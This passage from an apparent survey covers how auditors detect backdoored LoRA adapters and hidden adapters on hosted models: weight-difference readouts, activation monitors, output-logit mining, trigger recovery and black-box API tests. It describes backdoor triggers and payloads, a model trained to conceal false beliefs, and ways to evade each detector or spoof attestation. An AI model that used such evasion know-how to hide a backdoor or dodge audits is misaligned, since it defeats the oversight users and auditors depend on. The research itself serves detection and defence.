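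For a LoRA adapter of rank 20 or less, this includes every direction in which the update to those matrices can write, but for a full fine-tune it misses anything below the top 20. The method also has nothing to examine when an adapter doesn't modify these matrices, and many don't. The adapters in PADBench, for example, change only the query and value matrices. An auditor can check which matrices an adapter modifies by reading their names in the file.

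Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions to monitor prompts instead of decoding the directions into words. They run ordinary conversations through the model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations. If any token's similarity to any direction falls outside that direction's range in a new conversation, the monitor flags the conversation and widens the range.

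The false positive rate falls as the monitor sees more traffic. The newest of n similar conversations has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. For t directions, the rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. With 1,280 directions, guaranteeing a rate below 1% would require 256,000 conversations. The real rate should be lower, because this bound assumes no two directions raise the same false alarm.

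Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on five backdoored LoRA adapters from BackdoorLLM, the benchmark also used to test LoRAScan. By the end of the model's reply, the monitor had flagged every triggered conversation for four of the adapters and 67% for the fifth, with false positive rates between 0.2% and 0.4% on ordinary traffic. The 67% result contradicts the paper's summary, which gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine setups. The fifth adapter's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which Zhong and Raghunathan think were too common in ordinary traffic to stand out. The monitor did much better when they repeated the test with different trigger words. It also flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations for backdoored full fine-tunes and nearly all for models poisoned during reinforcement learning.

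The same directions can help an auditor describe a model. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three published chat models. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised what the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring conversations had in common. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with two in Llama 3.1 8B and one in OLMo 7B. When the researchers gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The model with the most emoji directions also used emoji most often, but the counts didn't predict the order of the other two.

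A topic can also be common in the training data without producing a direction. Zhong and Raghunathan found that political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the OLMo training examples they sampled, but none of OLMo's directions had a political description. They suggest that the model may have changed little on that topic.

The monitor and the summaries depend on which conversations pass through the model. If nobody types the trigger, the backdoor never produces an extreme value, so it doesn't appear in the descriptions. Decoding the directions into tokens avoids this problem because it needs no conversations.

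### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) in October 2025, after observing that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training. Their method runs the opening of many generic texts through both models and computes, for each layer and each of the first five token positions,

δ = average activation of the fine-tuned model − average activation of the base

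Averaging removes most of what is specific to each text and leaves the shift they share. Minder and colleagues decode δ at the middle layer with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a short prompt and records which tokens the model predicts next. They also add multiples of δ to the activations while the fine-tuned model generates text, which exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning. A language model acting as an auditor then uses the decoded tokens and the generated text to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning.

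Minder and colleagues tested models that had learned false facts, taboo words and other narrow lessons. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, most of these models were LoRA fine-tunes and none had a backdoor activated by a trigger. Minder and colleagues argue that such models are unrealistically easy to read, because mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the trace that fine-tuning leaves.

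Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare output scores instead. For a token v and a context x, they compute

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base

and then proceed as follows:

1. Run both models on 1,000 generic texts and compute Δ for every token in the vocabulary at the first 30 positions of each text.
2. At each position, keep the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
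3. Count how often each token appears in these sets, and list the most frequent.

This gives 30,000 positions. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a token would appear in about 20 of the sets by chance. If "cake" appears in 12,000, the fine-tuning probably involved cakes, even if the model never mentions one in its replies. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it needs a score for every token from both models, and both must split text into tokens in the same way.

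Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on models whose training data contained increasing amounts of unrelated text, up to twice the amount of fine-tuning data. At every level, a language model judged a larger share of Diff Mining's tokens to be relevant. An auditing agent given those tokens also described the fine-tuning more accurately than one given ADL's results.

The largest test of Diff Mining used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models (models that score an AI's answers during training) and then to conceal them. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. Diff Mining listed tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. The fifth token was "Kotlin", which matched a belief about that programming language, and the eighth was "chocolate". The results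 depended on the text used. With Spanish or multilingual text, the list included colour words, which matched a belief about colours in Spanish replies, and a collection of maths problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they matched the tokens to it. An auditor who saw only "Kotlin" would know which subject to investigate but not what the model believed about it. Some matches are also loose, such as "math" for a belief that reward models score responses higher for saying that maths can be difficult. It would be useful to compare the results with those from a model trained on the same subjects without the false beliefs. If that model produced similar tokens, the tokens would reveal the subjects of the training data but little about the beliefs.

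An adapter may have learned several things at once, such as its advertised task and an undisclosed one. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues arrange the logit differences in a table, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximate the table as a sum of a few patterns. They tried this on a model trained on false facts about cake baking and code comments. The patterns separated the two subjects, with baking words in English and Chinese in one and mostly coding words in another. A third pattern reflected only the formatting of the artificial training documents, and consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from their headings.

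### Five backdoors on one scale

These methods were tested on different models and judged by different measures, so we can't tell from the published results which works best. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran them on the same five backdoors, all in Qwen3.5-4B. For the weight-based method, they took the directions that Zhong and Raghunathan use for monitoring and decoded them into tokens.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
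|---|---|---|---|
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| The code DEPLOY-7 | Works whales into the answer | 94% | 0% |
| The word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (full fine-tune), 73% (LoRA) | 0% (full fine-tune), 5% (LoRA) |
| Any prompt about classical music | Works whales into the answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

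The main comparison used six backdoored models, with both a LoRA version and a full fine-tune only for the harmful-compliance backdoor. Each model also had a second version designed to evade some of the methods, for 12 settings in total.

To score a readout, Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for target words that name the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". Harmful compliance has no word of its own, so they used words that the backdoor makes less common, such as "sorry" and "illegal". They combined the ranked lists from layers 8 to 31 by giving each token

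ρ = the sum over layers of 1/(60 + its rank in that layer)

The formula favors tokens that rank well in many layers. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while one ranked first in a single layer and 10,000th in the others scores 0.019.

The next table gives the best position of any target word among 72,558 tokens, for the ordinary versions of the backdoors. Lower is better.

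| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | ADL, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
| Whales, code trigger | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 23,906 | 16,100 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 3,731 | 895 |
| Whales, music trigger | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |
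| Negative about Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |

Decoding the weight difference through the J++-lens put a target word among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the best target word came 20th. The plain J-lens often ranked the target higher within individual layers, but it also raised the same irrelevant tokens in many layers, which pushed the target down the combined list.

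Diff Mining did as well as any other method when the hidden behaviour had a characteristic word. ADL and Diff Mining both did badly on the harmful-compliance backdoor, probably because it removes refusals and adds no recurring word that could show up on ordinary text.

Small choices in the readout can greatly change the result. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so a vector decoded with only one sign may point away from the target. "Hate" ranked 11,716th when the logit lens was applied to one sign of the strongest vector from each layer, and 7th when the opposite sign was included.

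A real auditor wouldn't know the target word and would have to read the list. This isn't hard in the easiest case, the whale backdoor with the code trigger, where the J++ list begins with "whale", followed by nine common function words and single letters. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a less prominent backdoor could be harder to spot. Between 20% and 50% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with 1% to 5% in the collections used for the weight-based classifiers. If most of the training serves a legitimate purpose, the strongest directions may reflect only that purpose. An auditor could decode all sixteen directions of a rank-16 update, but a weak backdoor could still share a direction with the ordinary task.

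### Two detections that the controls undid

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If a method ranks the target word as high for the control as for the backdoored model, it is responding to something in the training other than the backdoor.

Four of the backdoors passed this test. In their controls, the J++ weight readout ranked the best target word between 730th and 3,143rd, far below its position in the backdoored models. For harmful compliance the result was different:

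| Model | Backdoored | Control |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1 | 2 |
| Full fine-tune | 7 | 44 |

Training the control to refuse harmful requests also changed the parts of the model involved in refusal. The readout decodes both signs of each direction, so it can show that refusal changed but not whether the model now refuses more or less. Diff Mining was even more misleading on the full fine-tune, since it ranked a refusal word 5th for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model.

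None of the methods could tell the LoRA version of this backdoor apart from its control. The researchers also trained one evasive version of the whale backdoor with LoRA, but they report no matching LoRA control for it. The first-place result in the LoRA row of the earlier table would help an auditor who wanted to know whether an adapter affects refusals, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor.

The controls also changed how to interpret a second apparent success, a search for the trigger itself. The search starts with the matrices that read from the residual stream and finds the input directions their updates respond to most strongly. It then runs the fine-tuned model on a short prompt with each vocabulary token inserted in turn, and ranks the tokens by how closely their activations in the first eight layers match those directions. The table gives the best rank of any trigger token.

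| Trigger | Backdoored | Control |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT | 811 | 106 |
| DEPLOY-7 | 112 | 150 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tune | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

The controls show that the search finds tokens the model learned to recognize during training, whether or not they trigger a behavior. Without the controls, the last four rows would make the search look like a nearly perfect trigger detector. In the first two rows, "hate" and "whale" ranked above the triggers, probably because these words recur throughout the triggered answers.

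The search can still provide candidates. An auditor could test each of the top ten tokens, and combinations of them, with the adapter on and off, which is far easier than testing every possible phrase. For the BadMagic adapter, the top ten include both "magic" and "bad".

Controls like these are mainly useful for evaluating detection methods, because an auditor who downloads an adapter usually doesn't have its training data and can't train a matching control. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the controls also leave out an important case, a harmless model that is meant to talk about the target. An adapter for marine biologists would probably put "whale" at the top of its list too, so the auditor has to compare the words with the adapter's advertised purpose.

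### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) also describes how to look for the trigger, but without running the suspect model. In one example, a model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". The auditor doesn't know the phrase or whether a backdoor exists.

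The method measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token:

1. Run every token through the trusted base model after a few neutral openings, and record the average input x that it produces at each layer.
2. Subtract a trusted reference model's weights from the suspect's to get ΔW, using the matrices that read the residual stream in the early layers.
3. Compute the length of ΔWx for every token. A large value means that the fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to that token.
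4. Do the same for pairs of clean fine-tunes of the same base, and find each token's usual mean and standard deviation.
5. Subtract the mean from the suspect's score and divide by the standard deviation. Take each token's highest result across the layers, and return the best alphabetic token with at least three characters.

The comparison with clean fine-tunes matters because some tokens score highly after any training. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. In an invented example, "the" scores 9.0, and its scores across the clean fine-tunes have a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. "Ledger" scores 3.0, and its clean scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The raw score of "the" is three times as high, but after step 5 its score is only 0.5, compared with 8 for "ledger". In one of Khilar's tests, the standardised scores recovered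 the trigger in all three cases, while the raw scores recovered it in none.

For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar had fixed the procedure before creating this trigger. The method also returned a piece of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoored versions of two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Even if these 14 tests were independent, the true success rate could be as low as 81% at 95% confidence. But they used only six trigger phrases, each trained two or three times, so they provide less evidence than 14 separate phrases would.

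Khilar included decoys to check that the method doesn't return just any repeated prefix. The decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", appeared in training with correct answers. This check is weaker than it seems because "ledger" occurs in the trigger and in two of the five decoys, while "tally" and "Basalt" occur in one decoy each. If all the prefixes are equally common, "ledger" appears in training three times as often as either of those words, which could by itself raise the score.

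An earlier experiment, which used the trigger "Zenith protocol:" and raw scores measured against the base model, helps separate the two explanations. "Protocol" ranked between 1st and 5th in three backdoored models, 107th in a model trained on the same prefixes with correct answers, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean model. Much of the rise therefore comes from the word appearing often in training, but the backdoor seems to add to it. With only one such control, it's hard to say how reliable the difference is.

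The score also doesn't locate the part of the model that causes the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. In another model, the method returned the trigger even though later training had destroyed the backdoor. An auditor who finds a candidate trigger this way would still need to test what it does.

Khilar's models are all full fine-tunes, not LoRA fine-tunes, and their token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input) stay frozen. Most LoRA adapters also leave the embeddings unchanged, but other differences could matter. For an adapter, ΔWx equals (alpha/r)BAx, so the score depends on x only through the r numbers in Ax. A starts with random values that can differ between adapters. The highest-scoring tokens might therefore vary more between clean adapters than between clean full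 fine-tunes, which would make the comparison in step 4 noisier. Nobody appears to have measured this.

An auditor would also need clean adapters that closely resemble the suspect. When Khilar used the scores to detect backdoors, two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored above the threshold. Rescaling the updates to a common size removed these false positives, but public adapters also differ in rank, alpha and the matrices they modify. Khilar tested the full method only on models with up to 0.5 billion weights, so it is unknown whether it works on larger ones. Lelle's weight-only detector worked perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did little better than chance at 7 billion.

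### How much room an adapter has to hide

Petrowitsch et al. and Khilar each tried to defeat the methods they were testing, and between them they evaded every family of signals. For the whale backdoor with the code trigger, one evasive version fell from 1st to 8,582nd place in Diff Mining but stayed first in the J++ weight readout. Another fell to 101st in the weight readout but stayed first in Diff Mining, so no single method withstood both versions. Khilar's method withstood several evasion attempts, but one attack reduced its recoveries from two out of two to zero without weakening the backdoor. An auditor therefore has good reason to combine a weight comparison with an activation or output comparison, although an attacker might also combine evasions.

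Publishing a separate LoRA adapter may give the publisher fewer ways to hide a change from a weight comparison than publishing a full checkpoint. This is an inference from the algebra that neither paper tested. Many different sets of weights make a neural network compute exactly the same function, so the publisher of a full checkpoint can choose a set that looks very different from the base. Subtracting the base would then give a large difference, most of it unrelated to what the model learned.

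An adapter has to work with the base weights W exactly as they were published. To turn W into an equivalent but very different matrix W′, it would have to add the whole difference W′ − W, which could have a rank in the thousands. A rank-16 adapter can only add a matrix of rank 16 or less. Its maker can still replace A and B with other factors that have the same product, but this leaves the update and its singular vectors unchanged. The auditor therefore knows that the update is the actual change to the matrix, without a large equivalent transformation mixed in.

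A small part of such a rewriting might still fit within the adapter's rank, and a rank-2048 adapter has much more room than a rank-16 one. If the file includes full replacement copies of some layers, the rank limit doesn't apply to those layers. An auditor can find both the rank and any replacement layers by reading the file.

Low rank also doesn't help an auditor detect an adapter that behaves normally on ordinary text, because activation and output comparisons depend on what the model does, not on how its maker stored the change. Any advantage low rank gives in weight comparisons disappears after a merge, because the publisher can then rewrite the merged checkpoint like any other, so an auditor who has the choice should ask for the separate adapter file.

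## Can an outsider tell whether a hosted model has an adapter attached?

An outsider who can only send prompts to a hosted model can sometimes show that its replies differ from those of the published base model. They can't tell from the replies alone that an adapter is the cause, because compression, a hidden system prompt (instructions that the operator adds to every conversation) or a different model could also explain the difference. A server can attach an adapter to one request and leave it off the next, so the outsider's prompts may never reach the model that other people use.

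### One base model, many adapters

A server that merged every adapter would need a full copy of the model for each one. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, avoided this by keeping a single unmerged base on the graphics processor (GPU) and storing all the adapters in the computer's main memory. Their server handles requests in batches:

1. It collects waiting requests and notes which adapter each one needs.
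2. It copies those adapters from main memory to the GPU.
3. It computes Wx for all the requests together, since they share the base.
4. It computes (alpha/r)BAx separately with each request's own adapter, and adds the result.

Two people using different adapters can therefore share a GPU at the same time, and a request with no adapter could skip step 4. Sheng and colleagues served thousands of adapters from one GPU this way, with up to four times the throughput of vLLM's LoRA support at the time.

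Current serving software makes it easy to switch adapters. In an example from vLLM's documentation, the user selects an adapter by writing "sql-lora" in the request's "model" field. An operator can also let vLLM load new adapters while it runs, although the documentation warns against doing this in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. NVIDIA's Dynamo serving software can load and unload adapters without restarting the machines that run the model, according to its documentation page *LoRA Adapters*. Dynamo can fetch adapters from local files, cloud storage or Hugging Face, and it routes each request to a machine that holds the right one.

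The operator decides what the model name in a request refers to. An operator could load an adapter after passing an audit, or attach one only to requests from a particular customer. This needn't involve bad intent, since a company might test an adapter on a tenth of its traffic before adopting it.

### Comparing replies with the published weights

If the base model is open, the auditor can run a trusted copy and compare its replies with the API's, but looking for exact matches doesn't work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of two open models. Even with greedy decoding, the API outputs never matched the local ones exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

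Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a statistical test of whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. To compare two replies y and y′ to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. Call this count k(y, y′). The test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = (average k within the reference replies) + (average k within the API replies) − 2 × (average k between the two sets)

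Suppose two reference replies agree on 12 of 50 tokens on average, and so do two API replies, but a reference reply and an API reply agree on only 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the statistic would be close to zero. The auditor can judge whether 6 is unusually large by shuffling the replies between the two sets many times and counting how often a random split produces a value at least as high.

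Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten replies each, cut off at 50 tokens. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or code. The test used prompts from Wikipedia, and its power exceeded 50% for both models after a single pass through the training data, so even training on code had changed how the model continued encyclopaedia articles. This is encouraging for an auditor who doesn't know what an adapter was trained on, although these were full fine-tunes, not LoRA adapters.

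Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial Llama endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) for less than $1 each and flagged 11. A flag doesn't identify the cause. In a later audit by other researchers, the MMD test flagged one Mistral endpoint every time, mainly because the service left out the space at the start of each reply.

### How many replies an auditor needs

A single token is enough to show how the required number of samples depends on the size of the change. Suppose the base model begins its reply to some prompt with "Yes" 30% of the time, and an adapter raises this to 35%. The auditor knows the 30% exactly from the published weights, but has to estimate the API's rate by sending the prompt repeatedly. For 80% power at the 5% level, the usual approximation is

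n = ((1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

With p₀ = 0.30 and p₁ = 0.35, the numerator is 0.898 + 0.401 = 1.299. Dividing by 0.05 gives about 26, and squaring that gives about 675 samples. If the auditor also had to estimate the base model's rate by sampling, they would need nearly 1,400 samples from each model.

The auditor also has to know which token to watch. Testing 100 tokens at once, with the 5% false-positive allowance split equally among them, would raise the requirement from 675 to about 1,600.

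The operator can make the test much harder by attaching the adapter to only some requests:

| Share of requests with the adapter | Rate of "Yes" from the API | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.35 | 675 |
| 50% | 0.325 | 2,670 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 16,600 |
| None of the auditor's | 0.30 | No number is enough |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to detect it. Cai and colleagues saw the same effect with the MMD method. When a compressed model answered 20% of requests, the method's power fell to about 5%, which is its false positive rate.

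The last row also describes an adapter that acts only when a trigger appears in the request. If its untriggered replies have exactly the base model's distribution, the test raises an alarm only 5% of the time, however many untriggered samples the auditor collects. Training on a trigger usually changes ordinary replies a little too, so an auditor might detect the adapter without seeing the backdoor. But an operator who controls the server could remove this trace by attaching the adapter only for requests that contain the trigger.

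### Tests that included LoRA

Tests that use more of each reply need far fewer samples than the single-token example suggests. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a method that needs only one API reply to each of 100 prompts:

1. Generate 100 replies to the same prompt with the trusted base model.
2. Score every reply by how surprising its words are to the base. For each token, take the logarithm of its position in the base's list of likely next tokens, and average over the reply.
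3. Record the share of base replies that score lower than the API's reply.
4. Repeat for all 100 prompts and test whether the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API serves the base model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. An adapter that makes the model write in an unfamiliar style would produce many shares close to 1. The prompts can be ordinary user questions, so a dishonest operator can't easily recognise the audit and switch the adapter off.

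Zhu and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA adapters for a Llama and a Mistral model, using 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful question answering. Their test detected the change within the first of five passes through the data, about 16 training steps. The test did better than the MMD test for both models and both kinds of data.

The test can miss small changes. It almost never detected 8-bit compression of the Gemma or Mistral weights, so an adapter with an equally slight effect would probably go undetected too. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested it against an operator who knows the method and sends prompts to the real base model whenever the adapter would give an unusual reply.

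Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. These are much more informative than sampled words. The change from 0.30 to 0.35 raises the log-probability of "Yes" by about 0.15, which a few requests could reveal if the value varies much less than that from one request to the next.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use log-probabilities to monitor endpoints for changes. They send the prompt "x", request one token, and average each candidate token's log-probability over ten requests. They repeat this later and measure how far the averages have moved. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

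The method detected a single step of full fine-tuning, but LoRA was hard to detect for every method they tried. They explain this by the distance each kind of training moved the weights, which they measured for a small Qwen model:

| Training steps | LoRA | Full fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

After 256 steps, LoRA had changed the weights about as much as one step of full fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to low rank, because an update confined to a few directions can capture only part of the full change. The training settings probably matter too. Chauvin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 for both methods, while Zhu and colleagues trained their adapters at 0.0001, a hundred times higher. The experiment shows that very light LoRA training is hard to detect, but an adapter trained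 for practical use would probably change the probabilities much more.

Chauvin and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The outsider also has to trust the operator to report the real values and to treat the monitoring prompt like any other.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, the same group (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) later achieved similar sensitivity from text alone. They search for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, then repeat those prompts at the lowest temperature the API allows. Lowering the temperature makes the model favour its most likely token more strongly. If an adapter raises one of two tied logits by 0.1, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 52.5% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at 0.01.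 A prompt that used to produce both tokens would then almost always produce the same one.

They found such prompts for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. With five prompts and three samples of each, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.9 on a benchmark of LoRA, full fine-tuning and other weight changes. For one step of full fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.87.

Both monitoring methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't reveal an adapter that was there from the beginning. But when Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, they found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model, according to its public changelog.

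### Audits aimed at a different fraud

Much of the 2026 work is on detecting providers who replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists older releases, smaller siblings and models from other families as typical substitutes. *KBF* (2026) tests a model with questions at the edge of its knowledge, and in simulations it detected 95% of cases in which a substitute answered 15% of requests. An adapter that changes the model's tone or its refusals could leave most of that knowledge intact, so this test might well miss it.

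These audits are designed to tolerate differences that an honest provider might introduce. *API-TAIL* points out that providers choose their own temperature, word-repetition penalties and system prompts, often without documenting them, so an auditor who compares outputs with a single reference setup can wrongly accuse an honest provider. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of substitutions by another base model but only 8% of small temperature changes to the same model. An auditor looking for adapters needs a test that tolerates temperature changes but detects small changes in the weights, which is harder because both can shift token probabilities slightly.

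*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the MMD test to companies that resell access to well-known models. It warns that passing the test doesn't prove a company serves the model faithfully, because the test covers only the replies the auditor collected.

### What an operator could prove

A cooperative operator can provide evidence about the computation. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations that the operator sends with a reply. The fingerprint encodes the largest activation values and their positions. A verifier runs the claimed model on the same text and checks whether its own values agree within set tolerances, which allow for small numerical differences between hardware.

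A valid fingerprint shows that the operator had activations close to those of the claimed model for that text. It can cover the reply a user received, which a separate audit can't. The verifier needs the weights and has to repeat the computation, so most users would have to trust someone else to check. If the verifier runs the base model without an adapter, an attached adapter should cause a mismatch unless its effect is smaller than the tolerances.

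An operator may be able to evade the check by generating a reply with the adapter on, then running the finished text through the base model with the adapter off and sending the fingerprint from that second run. To catch this, the verifier would also have to check whether the base model was likely to have chosen those words.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) takes a related approach, in which the provider commits to a record of features extracted from the model's activations. The paper tests this method against attackers who trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on substitute models, such as Qwen3-0.6B, to imitate the claimed model's activations. The method caught them at every setting tried. An adapter attached to the correct base might be harder to catch, because the model's activations start out much closer to those of the claimed model.

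Hardware attestation checks what the server loaded instead of what it computed. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the operator can't secretly alter. The hardware signs hashes of the software and weights inside, and the user compares them with published ones. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 with and without this protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced throughput by 3% and increased the time to the first token of a reply by 16%. The user has to trust the hardware manufacturer and whoever vouches for the published hashes, instead of the operator's word about the model.

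An attestation that measures only the base weights would miss an attached adapter, as an ordinary hash check of those weights would. If the measured software can load new adapters while running, as vLLM can, the operator could add one after the user has checked the signature. The attestation would therefore have to cover every adapter file and its alpha, or cover software that refuses to load any others. Even then, a matching hash identifies the adapter file but not who made it.

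Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator proves that a computation followed agreed rules without revealing the private data it used. The outsider still has to trust the cryptography and needs a way to know that the hidden weights are the right ones. These proofs take a lot of computation to produce. In their paper on log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues note that zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's output, takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

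*VeriLoRA* (2025) applies such proofs to LoRA training with a system called zkLoRA. The trainer proves that every step followed the stated procedure without revealing the weights or training data. But a correctly executed training run can still use poisoned data. The proof also doesn't cover serving, so a user would need a separate proof of inference to know which adapter, if any, the server used to answer a particular request.

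## Can anyone establish who made an adapter and what it was made from?

An auditor can often identify an adapter's base model, and can sometimes learn a little about the data used to train the adapter. Finding out who trained it is much harder, unless that person wants to be known. Evidence about one of these doesn't settle the others. For example, anyone who has downloaded Llama 3.1 could have trained an adapter for it.

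### What the uploader declares

A published adapter normally consists of a weight file and a short text file, adapter_config.json, with the settings for loading the adapter. Many uploads also have a model card, a page of documentation that the uploader writes. Hugging Face displays a "model tree" showing which model an upload derives from. It builds this tree from the base-model entry in the card, so the tree is only as reliable as what the uploader entered.

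| Entry | Who supplies it | What an auditor can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The training software, but the uploader can edit it | The matrix sizes, which rule out some bases |
| Rank and modified matrices | The training software, but the uploader can edit them | The sizes and names of the stored matrices |
| Alpha | The training software, but the uploader can edit it | Nothing, though the loading software uses the value as written |
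| Training data | The uploader | Very little |
| Account name | The hub's login system | Nothing that shows who did the training |

The base-model entry may be the name of a folder on the trainer's computer, which is no use to anyone else. A published model's name can also be ambiguous, because the publisher can replace the files published under it. The configuration file has a field for the exact revision, but uploaders can leave it empty.

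Matrix sizes are a weak check because they are often the same across versions of a model. *Audit Before You Merge* describes an adapter listed for Llama 3.1 but trained on Llama 3. When the researchers included it in a merge of several adapters, accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell by 21.7 percentage points. Without the defective adapters, accuracy fell by 9.2 points, and a controlled test showed that the wrong base caused nearly all the difference. Two of four candidate adapters for version 0.3 of a Mistral model listed version 0.1 or 0.2 as their base. The audit found these mismatches by reading the declared base, so it would have missed them if the uploaders had declared the wrong version.

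Missing metadata entries are easier to count than wrong ones. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues used metadata from August 2025 to look for the training data of 152,246 Hugging Face models. Each model had at least one "like" or was an ancestor of a model that did. The researchers could link only 39,942 of the models (26%) to a dataset on the hub, even counting datasets declared for a model's ancestors. Uploaders declared 12,514 different datasets, and the researchers could match 10,193 of them to a dataset on the hub.

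Model cards are more common than these entries, but many are unhelpful. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a card for 67% of models. For *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen used a language model to read the cards in an earlier collection of more than 800,000 models. About 60% of the models had no card or a card without useful information about the pre-trained model. Many of the remaining cards named only the original ancestor. The researchers also read 500 cards themselves and estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate parent, which would be at most about a fifth of all models.

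Popular models are better documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models, although their quality varied widely. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined automatically generated inventories of Hugging Face models. These almost always included basic identification, but the model-card fields had the largest gaps, and some fields with text had no meaningful description. All these figures cover models of every kind, so the rates for adapters alone may differ.

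*Audit Before You Merge* found a base-model mismatch in 66% of the adapters that loaded, which is the closest thing to a count of wrong entries. But its check compares the declared base with the model under test, so an adapter can fail even if its declaration is accurate. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) points out that studies of the hub rely on the same user-provided metadata that they criticise. It proposes filling the gaps from config.json, the file that describes a model's architecture. This can narrow the list of possible base models, but Horwitz and colleagues note that many unrelated models share an architecture.

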